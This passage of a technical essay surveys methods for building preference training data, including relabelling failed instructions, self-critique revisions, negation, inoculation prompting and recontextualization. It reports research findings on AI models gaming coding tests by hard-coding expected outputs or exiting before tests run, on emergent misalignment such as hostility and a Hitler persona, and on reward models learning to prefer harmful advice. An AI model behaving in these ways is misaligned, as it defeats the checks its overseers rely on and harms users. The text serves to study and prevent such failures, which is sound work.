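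Rewriting the instruction as "End with a period" can cause a worse problem. Suppose the chosen response ends with a question mark and the rejected one with a period. Both missed the original requirement, but only the rejected response meets the new one. The chosen response is no longer at least as good as the rejected one in every respect, and if the two were otherwise close, the label could be wrong.

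Huang and colleagues tried to avoid vague requirements by asking GPT-4o-mini for clear ones that can be checked objectively, preferably by code. They also told the rewriting model that the opposite of "forbidden to mention Van Gogh" is "must mention Van Gogh", not permission to mention him, because no response can violate a permission. Their corrections of bad inversions don't always follow this rule. For one requirement to encourage the user, the corrected opposite forbids encouragement, but for a similar requirement it only makes encouragement optional.

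An inexact inversion can make an instruction contradict itself, for example by requiring a response to end with a period when another requirement is to end with an emoji. Exact inversions can't cause this because the chosen response already satisfies the whole instruction. An inverted requirement can also clash with the rest of the system prompt, for example by forbidding encouragement when the prompt describes a supportive coach. The researchers ruled out conflicts between the original requirements, but didn't mention conflicts in their rewriting prompt.

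Some inversions produce instructions that hardly anyone would give, such as telling a chatbot to keep its topic vague so that users "do not understand the rating criteria". Huang and colleagues argue that learning a requirement is not fundamentally different from learning its opposite, and they deliberately asked for requirements that need not improve a response. Their argument is reasonable for quirks of format, but less so for qualities that every reader wants. The odd instructions didn't noticeably damage the smaller Llama model's other abilities. It scored 87.5% on a maths test before RPO and 88.1% after, and its coding score hardly changed.

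A larger problem is that RPO checks only the listed requirements. If the only requirement is "under 50 words", RPO would choose response A (correct, 40 words) over C (wrong, 300 words), then choose C over A under "at least 50 words". The second label repeats the mistake of reversing "A over C" by rule. Because each response is chosen under one of the two instructions, this can happen whenever they differ in a quality that matters under both, such as correctness. A developer could add "be correct" to the list and discard any pair that would require inverting it.

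### Dropping the missed requirements

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2025) removes missed requirements instead of inverting them. In the earlier example, dropping E and F leaves A, B, C and D. The first response meets all four and the second meets only D, so the first leads by 3, compared with 5 when E and F are inverted. A user is more likely to give the shortened instruction, because it contains no artificial opposites.

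However, dropping requirements produces fewer usable comparisons than inverting them. If one response meets A and B and another meets A, B and C, dropping C to suit the first response leaves them tied, since both meet A and B. Inverting C would make the first response the preferred one, but it would also treat a missed requirement as something the user wanted the model to miss.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues used this approach in reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if a response meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The model wrote six responses to each instruction. The researchers then shortened the instruction for two of the failed responses, which earned a reward of 1 under the shortened version and still earned 0 under the original. When choosing these two, they favoured responses the model had been uncertain about early in training, and later gave more weight to how many requirements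 a response met. They show that this amounts to learning two kinds of preference, one between responses to the same instruction and one between instructions for the same response. The second kind helps the model recognise which requirement it missed.

The researchers trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and tested each on seven benchmarks. Their method had the best score among the trained versions in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. On IFEval, for example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 met every requirement 81.0% of the time after training with their method, compared with 77.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning with partial credit and 72.6% before training. The same judge model assessed requirements such as style during both training and evaluation, which may have inflated some of the gains.

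Neither paper compares dropping and inverting under the same conditions. Huang and colleagues come closest with their KTO baseline, which learns from individual responses marked as good or bad. They dropped missed requirements from the instruction for good responses and satisfied ones for bad responses. The smaller Llama model scored 63.3 on SysBench with KTO and 67.1 with RPO, but its Multi-IF scores were nearly equal, at 68.8 and 69.2. The two methods also use different training algorithms, so these results don't show which treatment of missed requirements is better.

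### Finding a task that the agent did complete

A failed run by a software agent may contain a complete solution to a different task. Ding describes an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds one just above the user's price limit. The agent has failed to find an affordable supplier, but it has compared prices correctly. A request to compare the suppliers' prices would fit the run without negating the original instruction.

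In Ding's method, GPT-4o-mini lists what a failed run achieved and writes a new request for it. The request has to sound natural, match the original in complexity and claim only what the agent's observations support. A Qwen model then checks that the request matches the run. Human annotators judged 97.1% of the accepted requests valid on WebArena, a set of web tasks, and 96.0% on ToolBench, which tests the use of software tools. When Ding removed the confidence threshold for accepting a request, 15% of the WebArena requests were invalid.

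The relabelled runs were much more useful than failed runs marked with a warning. On web tasks held out from training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 14.5% of the time after training on the marked failures and 17.8% after training only on successes. Adding relabelled failures to the successes raised the success rate to 26.5%. Part of the gain came from preference pairs that contained the same run twice, with the new request in the chosen version and the original request in the rejected one. Without these pairs, the success rate was 24.0%.

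In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) use relabelling to build a written knowledge base for an agent without changing the model's weights. A language model summarises a failed run and describes a new task that the agent's behaviour would solve. BREW then runs the agent again on the new task and grades the result. Only about half of these runs succeed. A failure doesn't prove that the description was wrong, because the agent may behave differently the second time, but the check prevents BREW from recording unconfirmed successes.

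BREW turns a failed run into a warning about what went wrong and a successful run into a procedure to follow. On OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, the agent completed 61.7% of tasks with relabelling, 56.8% without it, and 53.3% with no knowledge base. Across three benchmarks and three ways of building the knowledge base, relabelling added 0.7 to 6.3 percentage points. But it also gave the agent extra practice runs, and Kirtania and colleagues didn't test the effect of the same number of extra runs on ordinary tasks.

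## Does a model's own critique show that its revision is better?

When a developer marks a model's revision as better than the draft it criticised, the label relies on three assumptions: the criticised fault was real, the revision removed it, and nothing else got worse. The label doesn't rely on symmetry of approval, because it needs no opposite instruction. The table shows how each of the three assumptions can fail when a user asks for a brief explanation of photosynthesis.

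| What goes wrong | Draft | Critique | Revision | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault isn't real | A (correct, 40 words) | It should say that plants make sugar from oxygen | 40 words, now wrong | Draft |
| The fault remains | B (correct, 300 words) | It is too long | B with a different opening sentence | About equal |
| Something else gets worse | B | It is too long | 40 words, with no mention of sunlight | Draft |

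The last row uses the earlier scores, which gave the explanation without sunlight 0 under "briefly" and B 0.5.

A label can still be correct when one of these conditions fails. Let $G$ be the value of the faults that the revision removes and $L$ the value of whatever it makes worse. The revision is better if

$$G > L$$

The critique is only a claim that there is something to gain. It gives no information about $L$. The revision may also improve the draft even if the critique is mistaken.

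### What Constitutional AI found

Bai and colleagues used critiques only in the first stage of training. A model answered 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful responses, then criticised and revised each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. In the second stage, a judge made the preference labels by comparing new responses from a model trained on the revisions. Constitutional AI therefore never used "revision over draft" as a preference label, but its first stage provides evidence about whether such a label would be correct.

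The researchers read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally more harmless than the drafts. They also tried asking for revisions without critiques, and scored the results with a preference model trained on human judgments of harmlessness. Critiques improved the scores of small models' revisions but made no noticeable difference for large models. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

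In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the draft gives tips. The first critique objects to the tips, and the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls the response perfect, but the model still adds a few words. The third critique is that the response should point out that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though the conversation doesn't mention children, and the last revision removes the point. If a developer labeled every revision as better than the version before it, only the first label would rest on a clearly sound critique. The last label would teach a model to leave out the legal warning that the third critique called for.

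The improvement probably came mostly from the request to remove harmful content, which works much like a contrastive prompt for a harmless response. If so, the reason to label the revision as better is that models usually comply with such a request, whatever the critique contains. The label also applies only to the requested quality. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision while helpfulness scores fell, so a developer who used these pairs to teach helpfulness would often be labeling the less helpful response as better.

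Smaller models have more trouble with the procedure. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters after disabling their tendency to refuse. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to notice that their answers were harmful, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often noticed the harm but kept the harmful content and added warnings. All four still did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety, so a model may recognise harm when choosing between options but miss it when writing a critique. Disabling refusals had also lowered Gemma's and Qwen's scores on other tests, which may partly explain their poor critiques.

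*Constitution or Collapse?* (Xue Zhang, 2025) replicated Constitutional AI with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Attacks meant to produce harmful answers succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 71% for a baseline without this training, but the average score for conversation quality was 9.8% lower. The final model also sometimes ended replies by repeatedly wishing the user a great day, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in many of the revisions. The revisions removed harmful content but added a new fault that no critique mentioned. In preference pairs, the emojis would also have provided an easy way to tell revisions from drafts.

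### Draft and revision as a preference pair

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, left out the judge and used drafts and revisions directly as DPO pairs. They wanted a chatbot that would avoid any subject named in its system prompt. They call the banned subject a "pink elephant", after the psychological effect in which trying not to think of something brings it to mind. They made the data in four steps:

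1. GPT-4 listed everyday topics and then about 2,500 pairs of similar things, such as Nike and Adidas. The researchers removed unsuitable entries from both lists. In each pair, one item became the banned subject and the other the permitted one.
2. StableBeluga2, a model with 70 billion parameters, planned a conversation that would start on the permitted subject and end with the chatbot mentioning the banned one. It then wrote the conversation.
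3. The same model criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to remove the banned subject and return to the permitted one.
4. The rewrite became the chosen response and the original reply the rejected one.

Planning made the conversations more natural but interfered with the revisions. When the plan was still in the prompt, the model tended to leave the banned subject in, presumably because the plan called for mentioning it. Castricato and colleagues therefore deleted the plan before asking for a critique.

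They also filtered the conversations by comparing both the text and numerical representations of its meaning with the name of the banned subject. They dropped a conversation if the chatbot mentioned the subject before its last reply, if the original last reply didn't mention it, or if the revision still did. These filters check that the original reply had the fault and that the revision removed it, but not whether the revision is otherwise as good as the original.

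The final dataset had 162,000 conversations. The researchers trained two OpenHermes models on it and tested them on pairs of subjects that were not in the training data. The table shows how often each model mentioned the subject.

| Model | No ban in the system prompt | Subject banned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes (7 billion parameters) | 33% | 36% |
| After training on the pairs | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes (13 billion) | 34% | 34% |
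| After training on the pairs | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 Chat (13 billion) | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

When there was no ban, the trained models mentioned the subject as often as they had before training, so they had learned to follow the ban and not just to avoid these subjects. Their scores on general benchmarks changed little. GPT-4 judged whether each response mentioned the subject. On a sample of 200 responses, it agreed with one human annotator 98.5% of the time and with another 94.5% of the time.

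This task suits self-revision. The researchers had planted the fault themselves, as in the earlier methods that ask for a bad answer, so the model didn't have to discover it to write a critique. A program could also check whether the fault was gone. But the comparison models had no training on this task, and the researchers tested neither revisions made without critiques nor labels from a judge. The results therefore show that training on the pairs works, but not that the critiques made the pairs better.

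### Finding faults on demand

A model asked to criticise a sound response may invent a fault. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this with more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models judged whether each program met its requirements. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows how often models rejected correct programs from HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks.

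| Model | Yes or no only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Every model rejected more correct programs when also prompted for an explanation and a fix. The increase was much smaller for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest of the five, than for GPT-4o. Across all the benchmarks, the models gave reasons for 4,190 mistaken rejections. In 48% the reason was an alleged logic error, often without an example that anyone could check, in 14% it was a requirement that the task didn't contain, and it was rarely style.

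To see what this means for preference labels, let $f$ be the share of drafts with a real fault, $h$ the share of faulty drafts that the critic rejects, and $e$ the share of sound drafts that it rejects. When the critic reports a fault, the probability that the draft really has one is

$$\frac{f h}{f h + (1-f)\,e}$$

GPT-4o rejected nearly every faulty HumanEval program under all three prompts. If half the drafts are faulty, its reports of a fault are right 79% of the time with the yes-or-no prompt and 58% with the prompt that asks for a fix. If one draft in ten is faulty, the figures fall to 29% and 13%. A critique is therefore weaker evidence of a fault when fewer drafts are faulty. Even when a draft is faulty, the critique may name the wrong fault.

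Jin and Chen's prompts at least let the model answer that the program was fine. Bai and colleagues asked the model to identify specific ways in which its response was harmful, which assumes that it was. Less suggestive wording seems to help. Chacón Menke and Phan found that listing the kinds of harm, and telling the model to recommend a refusal only "if necessary", prevented it from flagging harmless answers. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) recommends having the model list the program's requirements and then check each one, and reports that this reduces invented faults.

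### Counting repairs and damage

For questions with known answers, researchers can count how often revision corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a right answer wrong. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) did this with 29 open-weight models and three benchmarks. Each model saw its first answer and an instruction to check it, but no new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on inferring causes from correlations.

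Suppose a developer labeled every revision as better than its draft. Among pairs in which exactly one answer was right, the label would be correct only when the revision changed a wrong answer to a right one. The last column below, calculated from Zhang's counts, gives the share of these pairs with correct labels.

| Model and task | Drafts that were right | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts spoiled | Correct labels |
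|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), maths | 17% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (14 billion), maths | 80% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 75% |
| Olmo 3.1 (32 billion), reading | 86% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion), reading | 89% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 43% |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong drafts, and the larger one spoiled a much smaller share of its right ones. Yet most of the larger model's labels would be wrong, because it had few wrong drafts to repair and many right ones to spoil. With $a$ for the share of drafts that are right, $r$ for the repair rate and $d$ for the damage rate, most labels are correct only if

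$$\frac{r}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If 95% of a model's drafts are right, it would have to fix wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones for its revisions to be as accurate as its drafts. Self-revision is therefore most reliable as a source of labels when the drafts are poor.

In 68% to 96% of the pairs used for the table, both answers were right or both were wrong. The label on such a pair reflects at most a difference in explanation, and possibly only in wording. Zhang could check the original records for only two of the 82 combinations of model and task, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern.

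The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five versions of the instruction to check their answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, and strong encouragement to change the answer led models to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In one maths test, an Olmo model was told to keep its answer unless it could identify a specific contradiction. It never changed an answer, which avoids bad labels but produces no useful pairs.

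Finding the fault seems to be harder than fixing it. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models gained nothing or got slightly worse when they revised without help, while commercial reasoning models improved by up to 2.6%. Most models improved greatly when they were told what to fix. *CriticGen* (2026) measured revisions guided by a specific rubric item. A model trained for this task improved 73% of answers on the chosen item and made 7% worse. The least reliable model, Mistral 7B, improved 57% and made 27% worse. These figures don't count damage to qualities outside the chosen item. But *RefineRL* (2026), which tested an agent that repeatedly revised its solutions to competitive programming problems, concluded that spoiling correct solutions was not a major practical problem.

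### Keeping only the revisions that a judge prefers

A developer can restore the judging step to catch bad revisions. In *Refine-n-Judge*, Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) had a model revise an answer repeatedly and compare each revision with the previous version, stopping when it no longer preferred the new one. The fifth revision beat the second in 81% of comparisons with this check but only 33% without it, and answers revised without the check tended to become wordier.

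They then showed the judge the same pairs ten times in random order. It always preferred the first revision to the original answer. Its agreement with its earlier choices fell to 80% within the first four revisions, and to about 50% for the comparison that had ended the process. The same model wrote and judged the revisions, so its consistency doesn't prove that the first revision was better. But Bai and colleagues also found that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones made only minor improvements. A developer who wants pairs from a chain of revisions would therefore do better to compare the original draft with a later accepted version than to compare neighbouring late revisions.

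### A critique followed by the smallest possible edit

A judge can reject a revision that makes something else worse, but a developer can also limit how much the revision changes. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train reward models. It starts with a response that has lost a comparison. A stronger "teacher" model, GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B, receives this response along with its own answer to the same question. The teacher explains why the response lost, then corrects it with as few edits as possible. The corrected version becomes the chosen response.

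In the paper's example, a user asks how to get the last element of a list in Python, and the rejected response recommends `L[0]`, which gives the first element. The teacher changes only this, to `L[-1]`. The two responses have the same style and almost the same length, so a reward model can't rely on either to tell them apart. Similarly, a teacher could correct the false statement in response C and leave its other sentences unchanged. A model trained on that pair would then learn to prefer correct answers without also learning to prefer short ones. The method is less suited to a fault like response B's length, because cutting 300 words to 40 takes more than a small edit.

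The teacher also scores each corrected response from 1 to 10. Zhou and colleagues keep a pair only if the teacher changed something and the score rose by more than a threshold. A threshold of 3 points worked best. The teacher often gives the two versions nearly equal scores when it doesn't see its critique, so the researchers show it the critique, the edit and the rejected response's score before it rates the corrected version. Reward models trained with these scores reached 78.7% on RewardBench, compared with 75.8% for models trained with the blind scores.

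The critique may help the teacher notice small but real improvements. It may also lead the teacher to report an improvement because the teacher has just argued for one. The higher benchmark score shows that the larger score differences were useful for training, but it doesn't show that each pair was labeled correctly. The blind comparison is the more independent check on the labels.

The table shows how a reward model with 3 billion parameters scored on RewardBench as the researchers added each part of the method.

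| Training method | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference labels | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Plus the teacher's scores | 72.7% | 75.7% |
| Plus corrected responses | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| Plus training on the teacher's own answers | 79.5% | 80.2% |

The corrected responses brought gains of 4.1 and 3.0 percentage points. But the researchers used these pairs alongside the original ones, so some of the gain may come from having more data. They also didn't test the same edits without a written critique, though Bai and colleagues had found that large models didn't need one.

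## What does a model learn from training on an instruction and its opposite?

A reversed label is useful only if the trained model responds differently to an instruction and its opposite, and even correct labels don't guarantee that it will. A model may miss a "not", or it may learn to respond to an instruction's topic regardless of what the instruction says about it. Experiments with negated questions, training documents and system prompts have found both problems.

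### Answers that stay the same under "not"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city except Madrid correctly answers the second question. They built 105,048 examples from six benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and images. When the models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

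When the models changed an answer, the new one was of the right kind, such as another city, at least 87% of the time. But they were more likely to repeat an answer when their confidence in it was high, even though being able to identify the capital of Spain should make it easier to avoid naming it.

To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four of the open models. The word "not" weakened the retrieval of the original answer and strengthened a favourite alternative of the same kind, such as Paris in place of Madrid. Suppose a model scores Madrid at 10 and Paris at 4 for the ordinary question, and "not" lowers Madrid by 2 and raises Paris by 2. Madrid still scores higher, at 8 to 6. Negation changes the answer only if its combined effect on the two scores is larger than the original lead, just as a label reverses only if the weighted lead in the attribute is larger than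 the difference in shared quality.

The researchers' training method, ALiT, enlarges the effect until it is sufficient. With $\ell(x)$ for the model's scores on the original question and $\ell(x^{\text{neg}})$ for its scores on the negated one, the target scores are

$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell(x) + \beta\,\big[\ell(x^{\text{neg}}) - \ell(x)\big], \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

The method picks the smallest $\beta$ at which another answer leads the original answer by a set fraction of that answer's initial lead. In the example, Madrid led by 6, so if the fraction is one half, Paris has to lead by 3. This requires $\beta = 2.25$, which gives Paris 8.5 and Madrid 5.5. The model is then trained to match these targets on negated questions while keeping its answers to ordinary questions.

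Yoon and colleagues compared ALiT with three existing methods. They trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on one benchmark and tested it on the other five. The diversity score is low if a model keeps giving the same alternative.

| Training | Answer changed under negation | Changed answers of the right kind | Diversity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
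| Supervised training | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training, which makes an unwanted answer less likely | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

DPO almost eliminated repeated answers, but nearly half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. A likely reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so a model can lower it by making the rejected answer, "Madrid", very unlikely without learning what to say instead. Supervised training taught the model a few stock alternatives, but when the original answer was already the most likely one under negation, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training.

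These results show that preference pairs can teach a model to avoid one response without teaching it what the negated instruction asks for. They don't show how often a model would ignore an instruction like "do not be brief", because the test questions are short, factual and of a kind few users ask, such as what isn't the capital of Spain.

### Documents that warn against cheating

Experiments have also found that a model trained on documents that call a claim false may come to believe the claim, an effect known as negation neglect. A small, informal experiment published in August 2026 later tested whether something similar happens with *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

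The experiment used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and two sets of synthetic documents. One set described ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program before the tests could run. The other contained the same kind of documents with warnings added at the beginning and end. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each trained model for passing the faulty tests on 93 coding problems.

The two sets of documents had much the same effect, even though one carried warnings. When asked general questions about reward hacking, models trained on either set mentioned the specific cheats far more often than a model trained on neither. Both groups also began to cheat during reinforcement learning, at broadly similar rates, while the model trained on neither set did not.

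The evidence that the documents caused the cheating is weaker. Each group had only two runs, and the rates varied a lot between them. The models mostly ignored the cheats in the documents and wrote the expected test results directly into their code. The model without documents also spent most of its training learning to keep its reasoning short, so it had less opportunity to discover any cheat. A comparison with documents on an unrelated subject would have helped. The experiment showed no clear link between cheating and broader bad behaviour.

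### Asking for bad behaviour in order to prevent it

Training data may teach a model something useful along with something unwanted. For example, solutions to programming problems might be good examples of Python but pass only the tests provided. *Inoculation prompting* keeps these responses but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, which the developer removes when the model is in use. Two groups arrived at the method independently in October 2025, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*: Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025).

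Inoculation is a form of instruction relabelling, but it aims only to stop the model from showing the unwanted behaviour when it hasn't been asked to. Zhang and colleagues relabelled wrong answers to help a model give right ones.

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these answers, with or without an inoculation prompt, and then gave it new questions with a system prompt that mentioned neither trait.

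| Instruction during training | Capitalised English | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation prompt | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The training data contained no capitalised English, so the model had separated two traits that always occurred together. The separation was less complete under another neutral system prompt, which left out the words "Be concise"; there, the model inoculated against Spanish wrote capitalised English only 35% of the time.

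They then applied the method to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user may later express hostility towards humans. Inverted preferences can also spread between subjects in reward models. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs from one domain, either medicine or finance, with the harmful advice marked as chosen. Its preference for harmful advice in seven other domains rose from 0% to between 86.0% and 97.3%.

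When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples, the broad misalignment almost disappeared under ordinary prompts. The models still wrote insecure code, presumably because the added sentence described malice rather than insecure code.

Wichers and colleagues trained models on data with four different flaws. In one experiment, every solution in the training data was written only to pass a visible test case. Adding an instruction to the training prompts to write code that worked only on that case produced a model that solved more problems properly and cheated less. With two of the four wordings tested, a Qwen model did better than before training, even though the training data contained no proper solutions. The method also reduced flattery in maths tutoring, abuse in replies to Reddit posts and a false association in restaurant reviews. Unrelated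 instructions, such as one forbidding code in C#, worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

### Why the instruction makes a difference

Training changes a model most when the data is unlikely under the model's current behaviour. An instruction that already makes the bad response likely leaves less for training to change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures this as

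$$A(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $C_s$ is the context with the inoculation prompt and $C_0$ is a neutral context. Suppose the model would write a hard-coded solution 1% of the time in the neutral context and 50% of the time when the inoculation prompt asks it to cheat. To make that solution certain, training would have to raise its log probability by 4.6 in the neutral context but by only 0.7 with the inoculation prompt. The difference, 3.9, is $A$. The paper describes the prompt as explaining the behaviour away, so that the model doesn't have to become one that cheats in general.

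The same account applies to preference pairs. If judges favoured some responses because they were long, an instruction to write at length could explain those labels, provided it raises the probability of the chosen responses more than that of the rejected ones.

If this is right, prompts that bring out more of the bad behaviour before training should also work better as inoculation. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four tests. In a fifth, none of the prompts made the Qwen model cheat before training, yet several worked well as inoculation. Small changes in wording could also matter. In the tutoring test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

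Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation on six models, and it made two of them more likely to behave badly when told to. They also applied it to data without the unwanted behaviour, where the instruction no longer fitted the responses. This didn't significantly harm performance on the tasks themselves, but it reduced general instruction following in the model trained on Reddit replies, though not in the one trained on code.

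### "You write secure code"

Some system prompts can still bring out the unwanted behaviour in an inoculated model. Tan and colleagues tested the models trained on insecure code under several new system prompts. "You are evil" brought back the broad misalignment, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Surprisingly, so did "You write secure code". Although the last two instructions are opposites, both made some of the models misbehave in conversations unrelated to code.

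They found a similar effect during training. In a phenomenon called subliminal learning, a model told to love owls writes lists of random numbers, and a second model trained on those lists starts to prefer owls too. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10% before training. Inoculation prompts about loving owls and about hating owls both prevented this, but one about loving birds did not. The prompt apparently had to mention owls, whether favourably or not.

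In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested opposite instructions more systematically. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. Models trained without an inoculation prompt called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this behaviour in nine of ten models when they had no system prompt. When that instruction was restored, the nine models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time. They also did so at substantial rates when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

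The effect varied widely between training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. The effect also depended on the inoculation prompt. With a different one, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century might, only very similar prompts brought the behaviour back.

Training on responses the model wrote itself can also help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers to trivia questions, along with an inoculation prompt that told it to give such answers, and then asked it unrelated questions. When a Qwen model had written the false answers, prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt could cause misaligned replies, even one that called for right answers. When GPT-4.1 had written them, these similar prompts had no observed effect. The original inoculation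 prompt still produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time, down from 21.6%. A similar change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

Later studies found similar results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark unsafe examples and found that negating the prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour, although the strength of the effect varied widely. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal state they produce in Qwen models just before a response. Prompts whose states resembled the one from inoculated training brought back more of the behaviour, and this similarity predicted its return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation, but if the model represents two opposite prompts similarly, it would explain how they can have similar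 effects.

Another, simpler reason to expect this is that in ordinary inoculation, every example pairs the unwanted behaviour with the same instruction. The training data never includes a prompt on the same subject followed by good behaviour, so the model doesn't have to distinguish "adopt" from "never adopt". A developer who trains a model only on "be brief" can't assume that it will follow "do not be brief". Gallego's configurable models, by contrast, were trained on both system prompts, with a different response chosen under each.

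### Showing the model both sides

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, added the missing examples. They studied data in which nearly every response combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as technical vocabulary with reckless financial advice. They assumed that a developer could find a few clean responses, making up 5% of the data, that had only the wanted trait. The other responses received the usual inoculation prompt, here "You give reckless financial advice". The clean ones received prompts of four kinds:

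| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "You are a helpful assistant" |
| Unrelated statement | "Honey can remain edible for very long periods" |
| Opposite quality | "You provide careful, responsible financial guidance" |
| Direct negation | An order not to follow the inoculation prompt, which is then quoted |

Three of these prompts match the kinds of opposite distinguished earlier. The neutral prompt omits the request for reckless advice, the direct negation is an instruction not to give it, and the prompt for careful guidance is an instruction to do the contrary. The method didn't require deciding which of them was the real opposite, because a careful answer suits all three.

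The researchers repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training. They then tested six models, each with its own pair of traits, under prompts that didn't request the unwanted trait, including new negations such as "You do not give reckless financial advice". In every setup, the unwanted trait appeared much less often than after ordinary inoculation. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average. Part of the gain came from repeating the clean examples, but the choice of prompts also mattered, because repeating them just as often under the inoculation prompt gave worse results.

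Mistakenly sorting bad responses under the neutral and negated prompts made the unwanted behaviour considerably more common, but mistakenly sorting good responses under the inoculation prompt did little harm. When a developer is unsure about a response, it is therefore safer to treat it as bad. Replacing up to half of the bad responses under the inoculation prompt with good ones also reduced the unwanted behaviour under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

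### Rewarding honesty under an instruction to lie

*Recontextualization* takes this mismatch between response and instruction much further. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, developed it for cases where the reward itself is flawed and may favour bad behaviour. It has three steps:

1. The model writes responses under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, such as an instruction to be honest.
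2. The usual reward scores the responses.
3. The model trains on the responses as if it had written them under a more permissive prompt, such as an instruction to lie.

Suppose a user asks for an email, and the model writes an honest one under the first prompt. If approval is symmetric, this email should rank below a dishonest one under the instruction to lie. Recontextualization instead reinforces the honest email under that instruction. In the earlier notation, with $a$ for honesty, it in effect rewards $q + w\,a$ under both instructions, like the judge who prefers a refusal even when the instruction asks for a harmful answer.

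| Method | Response reinforced under "lie to the user" | Does it fit the instruction? |
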